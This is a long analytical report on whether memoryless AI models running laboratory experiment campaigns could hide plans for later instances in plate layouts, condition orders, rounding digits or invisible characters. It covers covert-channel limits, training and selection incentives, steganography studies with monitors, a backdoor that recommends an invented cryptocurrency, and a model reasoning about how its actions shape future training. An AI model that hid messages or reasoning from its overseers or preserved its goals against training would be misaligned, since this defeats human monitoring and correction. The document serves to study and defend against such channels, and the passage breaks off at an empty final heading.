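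The same formula applies to the readings. Suppose the model can predict with 90 per cent accuracy whether a condition will give a high or a low reading. It could then pass 0.53 bits per condition through the outcomes, or about 6 bits per plate. But the laboratory can learn at most H(0.1), or 0.47 bits, from a high-or-low reading with a 10 per cent chance of surprise. The hidden capacity and the most that the laboratory can learn always add up to one bit per condition, so the model could send a lot of information through the readings only by proposing uninformative experiments, whereas it could put messages in the layout without making the experiments less informative.

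Capacity is a long-run average, so it is a poor guide to short messages. Moskowitz and Kang describe a noiseless channel whose first bit takes one unit of time, the second takes two, the third takes four, and so on. Its capacity is zero because the average rate keeps falling toward zero, yet it delivers a four-bit message without error in 15 units of time. They propose a "small message criterion" based on a message's length and how quickly and accurately it gets through. This criterion suits a campaign of 20 rounds better than capacity does, since a model might need to pass on only one number.

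### Why a few bits may be enough

How long a message has to be depends on what the reader already knows. Explaining a plan for the remaining 13 plates to a stranger might take several pages. If the reader would come up with the same eight candidate plans in the same order, three bits are enough to identify the one to follow, however long each plan is.

A later instance has the same weights and record as the earlier one, so it might be able to rebuild the list of plans the earlier one chose from. The hidden message would then only have to identify the chosen plan, because the weights and the old entries supply its content. This works only if random sampling doesn't change the list or its order.

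The later instance also has to recognise that there is a message and read it by the same code. Sokota and colleagues illustrate this difficulty with a game in which the sender learns one of two messages and chooses among actions worth 4, 3 and 0 points. The pair earn a bonus if the receiver guesses the message. If the sender first learns always to take the 4 points, the receiver learns nothing from its actions and ignores them, so the sender has no reason to start signalling. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium. Using the 3-point action for one of the messages would lower the average score from actions by half a point but raise the chance of the bonus from 50% to 100%. Both players would gain if the bonus were worth more than one point, but neither can achieve this by changing its behaviour alone.

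Recognizing a message also takes up capacity. Suppose the later instance has no fixed code and tries 1,000 possible ones. If every message starts with a known 10-bit pattern, a plate with no message will match that pattern by accident under about one of the 1,000 codes. Lengthening the pattern to 20 bits cuts the chance of a false match to about one in 1,000 plates. A three-bit message then takes 23 bits, which fits easily into a layout but not into a choice among eight plates. If training had already fixed a code in the weights, the model would not need this search.

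Copies of a model agree on some things without communicating. Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026), in *More than Independent*, gave copies of one model the same quiz and put only some of the answers in each copy's private notes. The copies shared a wiki that had no search function or list of pages, so one copy could read another's page only by guessing its exact title. The rules forbade sharing answers. Averaged over five models, a copy that lacked an answer got it from another copy's page in 17 per cent of cases when there were two copies, and in 56 per cent when there were 128.

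The copies often chose the same titles because those were the obvious choices. About half the titles that copies of Qwen3-8B chose had the same wording, which restated the question. When Tan and colleagues mixed Qwen3-8B with Gemma 3 27B, the copies shared fewer answers than the results for each model alone would suggest, because the two models tended to choose different titles. In large groups, the copies also responded to what others had already written. A campaign's record could similarly set precedents, since by round 12 it contains eleven earlier proposals from the same model.

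However, a page title is much easier to agree on than a code hidden in a plate. Tan and colleagues cite other research that found weaker agreement when two copies had to settle on one exact steganographic scheme. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on games in which players win by independently making the same choice. The models often did as well as people or better, and models from the same family coordinated better than mixed ones. But they consistently failed at tasks that required numerical common sense, which matters for codes made of numbers and positions.

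More reasoning didn't help. GPT-oss-120B often produced an elaborate rationale and then picked the first option in a list that the researchers had shuffled. Two instances reading the same laboratory record would see its entries in the same order, so a habit of picking the first item might help them agree. It would help them less to agree on what a pattern of wells means.

### Capacity, robustness and detectability

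Salem and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off among how much an encoding can hold, how well it survives processing and how easily someone can find it. Characters that take up no space on the screen can hold many bits and are invisible to people, but simple software can find and delete them. Patterns in word choice hold only a few bits per sentence. They are harder to spot and more likely to survive ordinary processing, but harder for a model to use reliably.

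The carriers in the enzyme campaign differ in the same way. The layout holds 315 bits, all of which are lost if software assigns the wells. Rounding likewise erases any information in the spare digits. The choice among near-tied plates holds only 3 bits, but they survive any cleaning that leaves the tested conditions in the record. Text falls in between, depending on how much of a hidden pattern survives rewording.

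A model could give up capacity to gain robustness. The layout has room for 22 copies of a 14-bit number, enough for the number to survive many misplaced samples. But staff could find a pattern that repeats 22 times on one plate. Scrambling each copy differently would disguise the repetition, but the later instance would then have to work out the same scrambling, which makes it harder still for the two instances to agree.

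To stay hidden, a message must also fit the model's ordinary behaviour. A plate with a message can look like any other if the model normally varies its layouts at random, but if its layouts are normally tidy, even one bit requires a visible change. A laboratory that asks for randomised layouts therefore gives the model more room to hide a message, unless the laboratory does the randomising itself. Randomising is still good scientific practice because it stops differences between wells from favouring one condition.

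### How many hidden bits are too many?

To keep the bill from leaking information, Lampson proposed letting the customer determine it, for example by calculating it from the vendor's published specifications. The laboratory can do the same by assigning the wells itself. For channels that are hard to close, Lampson also suggested accepting some leakage and limiting it.

The US Defense Department suggested such limits in the 1980s in *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a section of its criteria for trusted computer systems. Covert channels let one program pass information to another in violation of a system's security policy. The guideline calls a rate above 100 bits per second high, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It considers rates below 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings and recommends that systems be able to audit the use of any channel that may exceed 1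 bit in 10 seconds.

Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, criticises the two lower limits because no specific policy justifies them, and argues that the right limit depends on what might leak. A program that leaks 10,000 bits per second from 10,000 satellite images would take more than an hour to release 0.2 per cent of them, so the threat may be negligible. A channel of 0.1 bits per second can leak a 64-bit encryption key in under 11 minutes. For a key that stays in use for eight hours, Gligor suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second.

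Limits on bits per second are poorly suited to a laboratory. At one plate a day, a channel that carries 440 bits per round averages about 0.005 bits per second, a twentieth of the lowest threshold in the Defense Department's guidance. The channel would not need auditing under that guidance, even though one plate could hold the number of the best layout many times over.

Lowering the rate by adding noise also slows honest use of the system. Moskowitz and Kang analyse a database that accepts an update only if every user approves it, which lets one user send signals by refusing. Random refusals by the others would obscure those signals. But if 15 users each refused 10 per cent of the time, an honest update would take almost five attempts on average, and at 30 per cent it would take more than 200.

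Current US guidance no longer sets a numerical limit on the capacity of covert channels. Open Security Architecture's *SC-31 Covert Channel Analysis* reproduces a control from NIST, the US standards agency, that requires organisations to reduce this capacity to values they define themselves. A laboratory would have to set its own limit per round, based on the decisions it wants to protect. For example, to keep a later instance from reliably learning whether temperatures were rising or falling, the laboratory would have to keep the total hidden capacity of all the proposals that instance can read below one bit.

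## What would lead a model to store plans in its experiments?

A model is most likely to learn to store plans in its experiments if training rewards it for the result of a whole campaign. A trace that it leaves in round 7 and uses in round 12 then raises its reward, even if nobody meant it to leave one. Training that scores each proposal individually doesn't directly reward leaving traces, although choosing between versions of a model can still reward it indirectly. A model has a separate reason to hide its traces mainly when training penalises storing the same information openly.

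### Scoring one answer or a whole campaign

Take again the plan that steps the temperature up and back down, in the case where the model can pass on the direction only through the order of the 12 conditions. When temperatures are rising, it uses order A with probability 1/2 + *a* and order B otherwise. When they are falling, it uses order A with probability 1/2 − *a*. The next instance guesses "rising" with probability 1/2 + *c* after order A and 1/2 − *c* after order B. If both directions are equally common, the guess is right with probability

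1/2 + 2*ac*.

Here *a* measures how strongly the model writes the direction into its proposals, and *c* measures how much it relies on the order when it reads them. When *a* = *c* = 1/2, the later instance is always right.

Training that scores whole campaigns can raise both *a* and *c*. If *c* is slightly positive, raising *a* makes more campaigns succeed, which in turn makes raising *c* more useful. If both are exactly zero, training raises neither, which is the babbling equilibrium from the signalling game of Sokota and colleagues. A small accidental habit is enough to leave that equilibrium, and one training run adjusts both because the same weights do the writing and the reading.

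When training scores each proposal alone, the order of the conditions doesn't affect how good a plate is, so the score gives no training signal for *a*. But training also scores the next proposal, which will be better if the model uses any pattern that happens to be in the earlier order. This training can therefore teach a model to read traces without teaching it to write them.

Campaign scoring favors storing plans only weakly at first. With *a* and *c* both at 0.05, the later instance is right 50.5 per cent of the time instead of 50. A gain that small equals one standard error of the success rate only after about 10,000 campaigns. No laboratory will run 10,000 campaigns of 20 plates to train a model, but a developer could run them with a simulated enzyme. A model might also start with larger values of *a* and *c* if earlier training had given it habits that happen to work as a code.

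### How selection can reward later rounds

Scoring answers one at a time is a weaker safeguard than it seems. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied algorithms whose outputs change their later inputs, as happens in a laboratory loop. They call an incentive "present" if some behaviour would improve performance, and "hidden" if the learner behaves as though the incentive did not exist. Changing the training method can lead the learner to act on a hidden incentive, even if the measure of performance stays the same.

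One of their tests is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by one point. An agent that always cooperates averages zero points per round, and one that always defects averages minus half a point. The agent can't see its previous move, and its whole policy is a single number, the probability of defecting, so it has no memory. The training counted only the immediate reward, which should have taught it to defect.

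With ordinary training, the agents almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. Each learner still optimized only the current reward, but selection favoured those whose earlier moves had led to good rewards later.

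A developer could add this kind of selection to a laboratory model without noticing. If they train ten versions on single proposals and keep the one whose campaigns find the best enzyme conditions, they have selected on whole campaigns once. Retraining on the records of the most successful campaigns would select on whole campaigns again. One choice among ten versions is a weak selection pressure compared with thousands of replacements in a simulation, but such choices add up over a product's history.

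Cooperation also appeared without any selection. In three of five runs, Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the average reward following each action, settled on cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time, even though it was set to ignore future rewards. The agent usually repeated its last move, so most of its cooperative moves followed cooperation and most of its defections followed defection. As a result, its estimated reward for cooperating was about as high as for defecting, or higher.

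The same confusion could arise in a laboratory. A version of the model that writes useful codes into its proposals will also tend to inherit records that contain them, which raises its scores on single proposals. If the developer compares scores across different records, training may reinforce the habit of writing codes because of this advantage. Comparing several proposals for the same record avoids this, since they all start with the same inherited codes.

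Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from whatever it set up. This reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma to nearly the ordinary level, though cooperation still reached 20 per cent in some runs with small populations. Context swapping did not work well in their simulation of a news recommender. Selection made the system more accurate there, but also made its users' interests drift faster and further. It increased the drift only among learners more than 60 per cent accurate, so a test on weak models could miss the effect.

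These agents left their environment in a better state for later, which isn't the same as leaving a message. A problem in control theory shows how the two are connected.

### Witsenhausen's counterexample

In 1968 Hans Witsenhausen described a system with two controllers that share no memory. The system starts in a state x₀, a random number with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The first controller sees x₀ exactly and can shift it by an amount u₁, which gives x₁ = x₀ + u₁. The second controller sees only a noisy reading, y = x₁ + z, where z has a standard deviation of 1. It subtracts its own correction u₂, leaving x₂ = x₁ − u₂. The aim is to minimise the average of

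k²u₁² + x₂².

The first controller therefore has perfect information but is penalized for acting, while the second can act without penalty but can't observe the state clearly. The difficulty comes entirely from the second controller's lack of memory. A single controller that remembered x₀ would incur no penalty, because it could wait and then subtract exactly x₀.

For systems like this, with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, a natural guess is that the best strategies are linear, meaning that each controller multiplies its observation by a constant. The usual benchmark has k = 0.2 and σ = 5. If the first controller does nothing, the second can only estimate x₁ from the noisy reading, at an average cost of 25/26, or 0.962. The best linear strategy reduces this only slightly, to 0.960.

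In Witsenhausen's alternative, the first controller moves the state to +5 if it is positive and to −5 if it is negative. The average squared shift is about 10.1, so the penalty for shifting is 0.04 × 10.1 = 0.404. The second controller then only has to tell apart two values ten units apart. Noise of size 1 almost never makes it confuse them, so it can remove the state almost perfectly.

Using more points lowers the total penalty further. If the first controller moves the state to the nearest point in a row spaced 7 units apart, the shift is never more than 3.5. The average squared shift is 49/12, which gives a penalty of 0.163. The second controller picks the wrong point about once in 2,150 tries, with a penalty of 49 each time, which adds an average of 0.023.

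| Strategy (k = 0.2, σ = 5) | First controller's cost | Second controller's cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First controller does nothing | 0 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Best linear strategy | 0.002 | 0.958 | 0.960 |
| Two points, at ±5 | 0.404 | under 0.001 | 0.404 |
| Two points, at ±4 | 0.363 | 0.002 | 0.365 |
| Points 7 units apart | 0.163 | 0.023 | 0.186 |

Numerical searches have brought the total down to about 0.167. In *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample*, Grover, Park and Sahai (2010) explain that some of the best strategies break each step into several smaller ones. They add that the optimal strategy was still unknown more than 40 years after Witsenhausen posed the problem.

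The advantage can be far greater than in the benchmark. At k = 0.01 and σ = 500, Grover and colleagues put the cost of the best linear strategy close to 1. Using points about 9.92 units apart lowers it to 0.00089, roughly 1,100 times less. They also proved that, with these settings, no strategy can have a cost below 0.00032, so the simple row of points is within a factor of three of the best possible.

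The first controller benefits from making the state easy for the second to read. A linear strategy can leave the state anywhere in a continuous range, where the second controller can't distinguish 4.0 from 4.5. A strategy with steps does somewhat worse at first, but it leaves only a few possible values, spaced widely enough for the second controller to distinguish them despite the noise.

A laboratory model could do the same with temperatures. Suppose the record contains only the incubator's measured temperatures, which may be off by a degree. If the model requests 45, 50 and 55 degrees instead of 46.3, 49.1 and 53.8, a later instance can recover the exact temperatures requested. The plates may be slightly less informative, but the campaign as a whole can benefit. A careful chemist might choose round numbers for the same reason.

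### Signalling without deception

Grover and Sahai (2010), in *Implicit and explicit communication in decentralized control*, call this implicit communication. They use the term when the system itself generates the message, when the system under control serves as the channel, or both. Control actions then both reduce the immediate cost and pass on information that lowers later costs.

Chen and Gündüz (2026), in *The Control Plant as A Communication Channel*, designed a scheme of this kind for a leader and a follower who steer a system together. Only the leader knows the target, and the two have no separate way to communicate, but both see the system's state exactly. At each step *t* the leader applies

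v_t = −K x_t + c_t + s_t,

where −K x_t is an ordinary correction based on the current state x_t, c_t is an offset that both can compute, and s_t is a small signal that encodes the target. The follower knows the rules of the system and its own input, so it can subtract everything except s_t and some random noise. It uses what remains to update its estimate of the target.

Chen and Gündüz prove that the follower's error shrinks to zero over time, provided the signal has some power in every direction at every step. A stronger signal informs the follower sooner, but it also disturbs the system and raises the leader's control cost. In their simulations, a suitable signal strength brought the total control cost close to the lowest possible with an open channel. Engineers designed the code and gave it to both controllers, so the result shows how well signalling through a system can work, but not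 that training would discover it.

Neither problem rewards secrecy, because the cost functions contain no observer, and anyone who knew the strategy could read the signals. If staff found that the order of conditions on a plate encoded the direction of a temperature sweep, this might be the most efficient way to run a good campaign with the memory available, and wouldn't by itself be evidence that the model was deceiving them. Training a model to be honest in what it states might not stop it from signalling, because it can signal without stating anything false.

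An open channel can remove the benefit of signalling through the system. Grover and Sahai describe an older result under which this implicit communication has no advantage if the controllers also have a noiseless channel that has unlimited capacity and is faster than the system. Real channels are limited, and Grover and Sahai show that it can be best to combine a limited channel with signals through the system. In the laboratory, a reliable notes field with plenty of room would remove most of the performance benefit of encoding information in plates, but a field limited to a few words might not.

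### Codes that training produced unasked

For a model to learn a code that is hidden as well as useful, training usually has to penalize the open version. An early example is CycleGAN, a system that learned to turn aerial photographs into street maps and the maps back into photographs. Training rewarded it for maps that looked like ordinary maps and for reconstructed photographs that matched the originals. Casey Chu, Andrey Zhmoginov and Mark Sandler reported in 2017 that the reconstructions included details the maps didn't visibly contain, such as a pattern of dark dots on a white roof. One network had encoded the details in the map as a faint pattern, and the other had learned to decode it. As in a laboratory loop, the system received its own output as input, and its reward depended on what it could recover.

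Language models have developed codes under similar pressure. In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) trained small models on tasks they solve better when they write out intermediate steps. The reward was one for a correct answer, minus a penalty for each use of certain words in the reasoning, and no prompt suggested using a code.

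In one task, the model had to follow a coin through a series of flips without writing "heads" or "tails". It used two unrelated letters instead and still got 98 per cent of answers right. To check whether it relied on these letters, the researchers started its reasoning with a fixed letter regardless of the coin's state. Accuracy fell to about 55 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When they penalised another model for using the names of characters in stories, it replaced those names, and also replaced names it had never been penalised for using.

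This is weak evidence about hiding. The monitor was a list of forbidden words, and a person reading the reasoning could have worked out many of the substitutions. The codes were hard to learn. Only one of three final coin runs succeeded within six hours of training, and the researchers introduced the penalties in stages because a model found codes more easily once it could do the task. The information also stayed within one answer, whereas a laboratory code would have to work across separate queries.

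A laboratory may be making a mistake if it penalises the model for writing plans in its justifications. If campaigns still go better with a plan, the penalty creates an incentive to put the same information somewhere less visible.

In *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) cite a 2024 experiment by Mathew and colleagues as a demonstration that reinforcement learning against a monitor can also produce hidden messages in ordinary text. They distinguish this from hidden reasoning, in which a model does a calculation inside text that appears to be about something else. They found hidden reasoning much harder to learn, except in a task with many arbitrary choices.

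In that task, the model tries several ways to pack items of different weights. It can try them in any combination, so its choice of packings can encode a running total for a second, hidden problem. Schulz and colleagues described the code in the prompt but rewarded only the final answer to the hidden problem. A model with 35 billion parameters stayed at chance. One with 397 billion reached 100 per cent by step 30 of training and used the code correctly throughout.

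The large model didn't invent the code, but its behavior shows that a reward for the outcome alone can lead a model to adopt a code it knows about. Schulz and colleagues suggest that arbitrary choices make this easier because the model has no other work to do in those positions. A plate layout consists largely of such choices, and a laboratory model would often need only to pass on a fact, which is the easier of the two skills.

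### A model that considers its successors

A model could also store a plan deliberately, because it reasons that a later instance will read it. This would require it to think beyond the current query. In October 2026 the safety organisation Apollo Research published *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026). While reading transcripts of ordinary tests, Højmark and Newman noticed that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions might affect future models through training. For example, it considered that training could reinforce a misaligned action and make it more likely later, and it took this into account when deciding what to do. Neither the prompts nor the test environments mentioned training or future models.

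Højmark and Newman think this reasoning probably came from habits the model acquired in reinforcement learning, such as thinking about how tests work and what earns reward. The model seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers intended, but Højmark and Newman warn that similar reasoning could preserve bad goals.

The GLM-5.3 report bears only indirectly on laboratory records. GLM-5.3 was considering changes to the weights, whereas a memoryless model that stores a plan would rely on the weights staying the same while the record changes. The report also describes reasoning that people could read, and it doesn't describe any codes. Still, it makes it harder to assume that a model without memory will treat each query as if nothing came after it. The connection is closer for a laboratory that retrains its model on the results of each campaign, because the model's proposals then affect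 its successor's weights.

### The Scientist AI's training safeguards

In their design for the Scientist AI, Fornasiere and colleagues try to remove the incentive from training. They require consequence invariance, which means that training must give the estimator, the component that outputs probabilities, no signal about what its predictions led to. This excludes ordinary reinforcement learning and any objective that optimises expected future performance. In the example with two orders of conditions, training would never push on *a*.

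The formal paper of 2026 applies the requirement to the training process, not to the finished predictor. In it, Bengio and colleagues point out that a predictor can be perfectly invariant but useless, for instance if it always gives the same answer. A partly trained predictor will almost certainly make lopsided errors that break the invariance.

Full invariance would also prevent a predictor from implementing a rule that steers a state toward a nonzero target from both sides of zero. For example, a rule might push a state *x* toward a target *g* with strength *g* − *x*. At the mirror-image position −*x*, the push is *g* + *x*. Invariance in this example requires the two pushes to be opposites, which is true only if *g* = 0. A real predictor's errors could still break this invariance, but training would not reward those errors for the outcomes they led to.

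Krueger and colleagues' results suggest an objection, which is that selection can reward consequences even when training doesn't. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues consider a related case, where someone might use reinforcement learning to tune the training settings. They argue that this remains safe because the system learns from a fixed dataset inside a computer. Krueger and colleagues' analysis supports this argument, because if outputs can't affect future data, the incentive is absent and no selection method can reveal it.

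The research cycle weakens that reply, because the system's outputs do affect future data once results from experiments it proposed enter the training data of its next version. If the developers then choose between versions by how well their campaigns went, they reward versions for the consequences of their outputs. They could avoid this by comparing versions on a fixed set of old experiments, but then they would not be selecting for what the laboratory cares about.

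Another safeguard is that every query should have only one correct answer. Bengio and colleagues worry that if several probabilities were equally correct, a hidden agent could choose among them to influence events. A query can have more than one correct answer when it assumes something impossible, because the conditional probability is then zero divided by zero. They would reject such queries. For all others, the data and the prior determine one probability.

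This prevents the estimator from storing much extra information in its answers, but it can still store some, because a real network only approximates the correct probability. If its answers are accurate to two decimal places and it reports six, the last four digits of each answer can hold about 13 bits, which rounding to two places would remove.

The third safeguard addresses the possibility that a theory might explain the data well but also contain hidden instructions, a concern Bengio and colleagues trace to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Their prior halves a theory's probability for every extra bit in its description. Ten bits of instructions reduce it by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and an elaborate agenda would need many more bits. Bengio and colleagues also expect the instructions to make the theory's predictions worse, though they say the threat needs more research.

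Evidence can outweigh a prior of this size. If an additional mechanism improved the prediction of each of the campaign's 1,920 readings by 0.01 bits, it would gain 19.2 bits in total. Even if it added 10 bits to the theory's description, the theory would be about 590 times more probable with it than without it. In an exact calculation, it seems that a theory with the useful mechanism and no hidden instructions should still be preferred, because it would be shorter and fit equally well. But a network trained with limited computing power may never find the shorter theory.

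### Do the safeguards cover the experiment generator?

A laboratory loop depends most on the component that proposes experiments, but the safeguards fit that component less well. The generator in the 2025 proposal favours informative experiments. When eight plates are about equally informative, all eight are good answers, so the requirement of one correct answer can't apply to the choice of an individual plate.

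But it can apply to the probabilities. A correctly trained generator would give each of the eight plates a probability of 1/8 whether temperatures were rising or falling, so its choice would carry no information about the direction. A generator that picked from plates 1 to 4 when temperatures were rising and from 5 to 8 when they were falling would be wrong, even though each proposal looked fine. At its optimum, Bengio and colleagues' training method gives exactly the correct probabilities.

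It is uncertain how close a real generator comes to that optimum. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that limited training can miss whole regions of good options. With eight plates, a developer could sample repeatedly and compare the frequencies, but a single plate has about 2³¹⁵ possible layouts, too many for any amount of sampling to show that the generator treats them all alike. If ordinary software made the arbitrary choices at random, the developer would not need to trust the generator to do so.

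The prior does little to prevent this, because it penalises bits in theories but not in proposals. A generator could fill all 315 bits of a layout without making any theory longer. Even a prior that covered the generator's own rules would barely penalise an instruction as short as "use order A when temperatures are rising".

Fornasiere and colleagues give the generator more freedom. Their generator produces hypotheses and arguments instead of running experiments, and they write that it needn't meet the same safety standards as the estimator, which has to approve what the generator does. They compare this to a mathematical proof, which a reader can check without trusting its author. The comparison works for harm and truth, because the estimator can find what is wrong with a dangerous or false proposal. It works less well for stored information, because if all eight plates are safe and informative,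 the estimator should approve all eight, and the choice among them still holds 3 bits.

The best argument that the generator won't store plans in its experiments is that, in the 2025 proposal, training rewards it for the estimated information gain of one experiment at a time. It therefore isn't directly rewarded for leaving traces for later rounds.

That restriction may hurt a laboratory's results, because the most informative next plate isn't always the best start to a 20-round campaign. For example, a plate that calibrates the detector might reveal little about the enzyme but make every later plate more useful. Training a generator on whole simulated campaigns would teach it to run such plates, but would also reward it for encoding information in its plates whenever that helped a later round.

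## Can current models write state into their outputs and read it back?

Current models can write state into their outputs and read it back when instructed to. In the most direct test, small models trained for this updated a hidden eight-bit state correctly about nine times in ten, and large reasoning models given only a prompt did so up to eight times in ten. Newer models can often read a hidden message from another session even if the two sessions never agreed on a code. Models are much worse at carrying out a calculation inside text that appears to be about something else, but a laboratory model would rarely need to do this. None of these tests used experimental designs or ran for many rounds.

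### An eight-bit state in invisible characters

Salem and colleagues first demonstrated implicit memory with a counter. They used a short prompt to instruct the model to answer the user, add one invisible character to the answer and copy any such characters already in the input. The number of invisible characters is the minimum number of earlier interactions, because a user may paste in an old version of a text instead of the latest one. A second counter went up only when the input mentioned profit.

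In their main experiment, Salem and colleagues test a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour planted in a model. They call it a time bomb because it needs evidence from several interactions before it acts. The model looks for eight signs that a user's business is in financial trouble. Each sign has its own bit, which changes from 0 to 1 when the sign appears. Once all eight bits are 1, the model recommends an invented cryptocurrency.

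The update rule is a bitwise OR, which gives 1 in each position where either input has a 1:

new state = carried state OR signs in the current input.

Suppose the bits stand, in order, for a net loss, a cash-flow deficit, a supplier blacklist, reduced credit, a breach of loan terms, a tax lien, a court judgment and missed payroll. An earlier answer recorded a net loss and reduced credit. The user pastes that answer into a new session, mentions the loss again and adds that the staff haven't been paid.

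| | Bits |
|---|---|
| Carried state | 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 |
| Signs in the current input | 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 |
| New state | 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1 |

This rule suits an append-only memory, since bits never go back to 0. A session that receives two old answers can combine them in any order. But the model can never correct a bit it set by mistake.

To build the test data, Salem and colleagues had GPT-4o write 6,000 user queries that mentioned anything from none to all of the signs. They used GPT-4o's own labels for the queries as the correct answers. They then paired each query with five random eight-bit states to simulate a past, which gave 30,000 inputs. Each test therefore covers one update rather than a real chain of sessions.

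In the prompting test, the deployer's standing instructions explained the signs and the code to the model, with some examples. Of the 999 inputs, a third had no carried state, a third had a carried state and a third had all eight bits set. In the fine-tuning test, the researchers trained six open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on three quarters of the data, mixed with about 41,000 ordinary examples, and tested them on the remaining quarter. These models needed no instructions because training had put the code into their weights.

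An update is exact only if all eight bits are right, and a random guess has a 1 in 256 chance of that. The table gives the range within each group, in per cent.

| Models | Exact, no carried state | Exact, with carried state | Single bits right, with carried state | Backdoor acted too early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, without reasoning | 12.9–26.4 | 26.7–31.2 | 79.7–84.5 | 13.2–29.4 |
| Prompted, with reasoning | 56.2–65.8 | 52.3–81.1 | 87.9–97.2 | 0.0–2.3 |
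| Small, fine-tuned | 77.8–82.4 | 88.6–90.8 | 98.0–98.5 | 1.3–1.9 |

Reasoning made a large difference even within one model. GPT-5.2 updated a carried state exactly in 31.2 per cent of cases with reasoning off and in 81.1 per cent with reasoning set to high. Salem and colleagues think reasoning lets the model check for each sign and update the state before it starts its answer, though they couldn't see the reasoning to confirm this.

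After fine-tuning, the backdoored models' average loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) on 10,000 ordinary examples differed by less than 1 per cent from that of clean models. A laboratory that downloaded a backdoored model would be unlikely to notice the code from the quality of the model's output.

All of this implicit memory is induced rather than organic, because the researchers supplied the code and told or trained the models to use it.

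### Most errors came from judging the text

Most models did better with a carried state than without one, even though they had more to do. The OR rule explains this. Where the carried bit is already 1, the correct result is 1 whatever the new text contains, so misjudging the text doesn't change the result. If about half the bits in the random states were ones, a carried state should halve the errors that come from misjudging the text.

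The figures for the best models fit this closely. With no carried state, GPT-5.2 at its high setting got 5.1 per cent of bits wrong. Half of that is about 2.6 per cent, and its error rate with a carried state was 3.0 per cent. For the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the prediction was 1.4 per cent and the result was 1.5 per cent. These models therefore copied the state with hardly any mistakes, and nearly all their errors came from misjudging what the text meant. For GPT-5.2 without reasoning, misjudgement alone would give an error rate of about 9 per cent, but the model got 17.5 per cent of bits wrong, so it must also have miscopied much of the state.

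Misjudgement would matter less in the enzyme campaign, where the model already knows whether temperatures are rising and only has to record it. The exact scores above probably understate how reliably a strong model could store a simple decision in invisible characters.

The small fine-tuned models lead partly because of the test's design. GPT-4o's labels were the correct answers, and the small models trained on thousands of them, while the prompted models saw only a few examples. Each query also appears with five different states, so unless the researchers split the data by query, many test queries had already appeared in training. Even so, GPT-4o exactly reproduced its own labels in only 12.9 per cent of the cases with no carried state. It could evidently classify the queries, so much of its trouble probably came from having to record the result while answering the user.

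Salem and colleagues found a similar effect with a subtler code, which stores the eight bits in the number and kind of examples an answer gives. When they told GPT-5.2 which bits to encode, it got all of them right in 98 of 100 answers. When it had to find the signs in the query first, it succeeded only 18 per cent of the time, compared with 65.5 per cent using invisible characters at the same setting.

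### Hiding a message is easier than hiding a calculation

Salem and colleagues measured whether the models could carry state, but not whether anyone would notice. Zolkowski, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues added a monitor that looked for hidden content (*Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs*, 2025). Under standard conditions, the frontier models of the time couldn't encode even short messages without the monitor noticing. They could succeed with help, such as an unmonitored scratchpad and a chance to agree on a code with the reader.

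A laboratory might unintentionally provide both kinds of help. A reasoning model's written working is an unmonitored scratchpad if nobody reads it, and identical weights may partly make up for the lack of an agreed code. An ordinary laboratory loop is therefore closer to the conditions under which encoding succeeded than it first appears.

Zolkowski and colleagues also studied encoded reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in encoded text. The models could do this to some extent on a simple task that required tracking a changing state, but they could rarely hide the reasoning inside an unrelated answer well enough to fool a monitor.

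Two later evaluations tested the skills separately. *NEST* tested 34 models, from past generations to the frontier of its time, on five datasets. In one experiment, each model had to solve a problem while hiding its reasoning inside an innocent answer to an unrelated question. For comparison, the models also solved problems after writing meaningless filler. They did better with filler than with hidden reasoning for every combination of model and problem type, so the hidden reasoning wasn't helping them.

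In the other experiment, the models received a sequence of numbers and only had to embed it. Claude Opus 4.5 embedded sequences of eight single digits without errors. On 4-digit sequences it scored 92 per cent for partial accuracy per number, but only 54 per cent of its sequences were exactly right. Eight decimal digits can hold about 27 bits, nearly twice the 14 bits a model would need to identify the best of 10,000 plate layouts.

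Schulz and colleagues found the same division in models they ran in July 2026. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.5, a code and two worked examples, then had them hide ten values in a sentence or two of ordinary text. Several models could encode the values accurately without making the monitor suspicious when the prompt contained them, but essentially none could when they had to compute the values themselves. For the computation, the models had to track a ball hidden under one of five cups through a series of moves. They got the first few positions right but did no better than chance on the rest, which suggests that they worked out a few steps internally and never used the hidden text to continue.

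The exception was the packing task, where a model can encode information in its arbitrary choices of items. GPT-5.5 tracked a hidden value through 24 steps of this task and gave the right final answer 92 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent when it had to answer directly. None of the other eight models tested succeeded. Schulz and colleagues also repeated Zolkowski and colleagues' earlier experiments and concluded that the small improvement reported in them probably did not come from hidden reasoning.

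Training only partly closes the gap. When Schulz and colleagues trained models on correct examples, the models learned to hide given values in 300 to 2,100 steps. Learning to hide a calculation took 2.4 to 20 times as long when it succeeded, and several runs failed to learn it within their training budgets.

The easier skill would be enough to find the best of 10,000 layouts. Each instance can compare its thousand candidates in its own working and then hide only the number of the winner. It would not need to hide the calculation unless the laboratory read all of that working.

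### Writing and reading can fail separately

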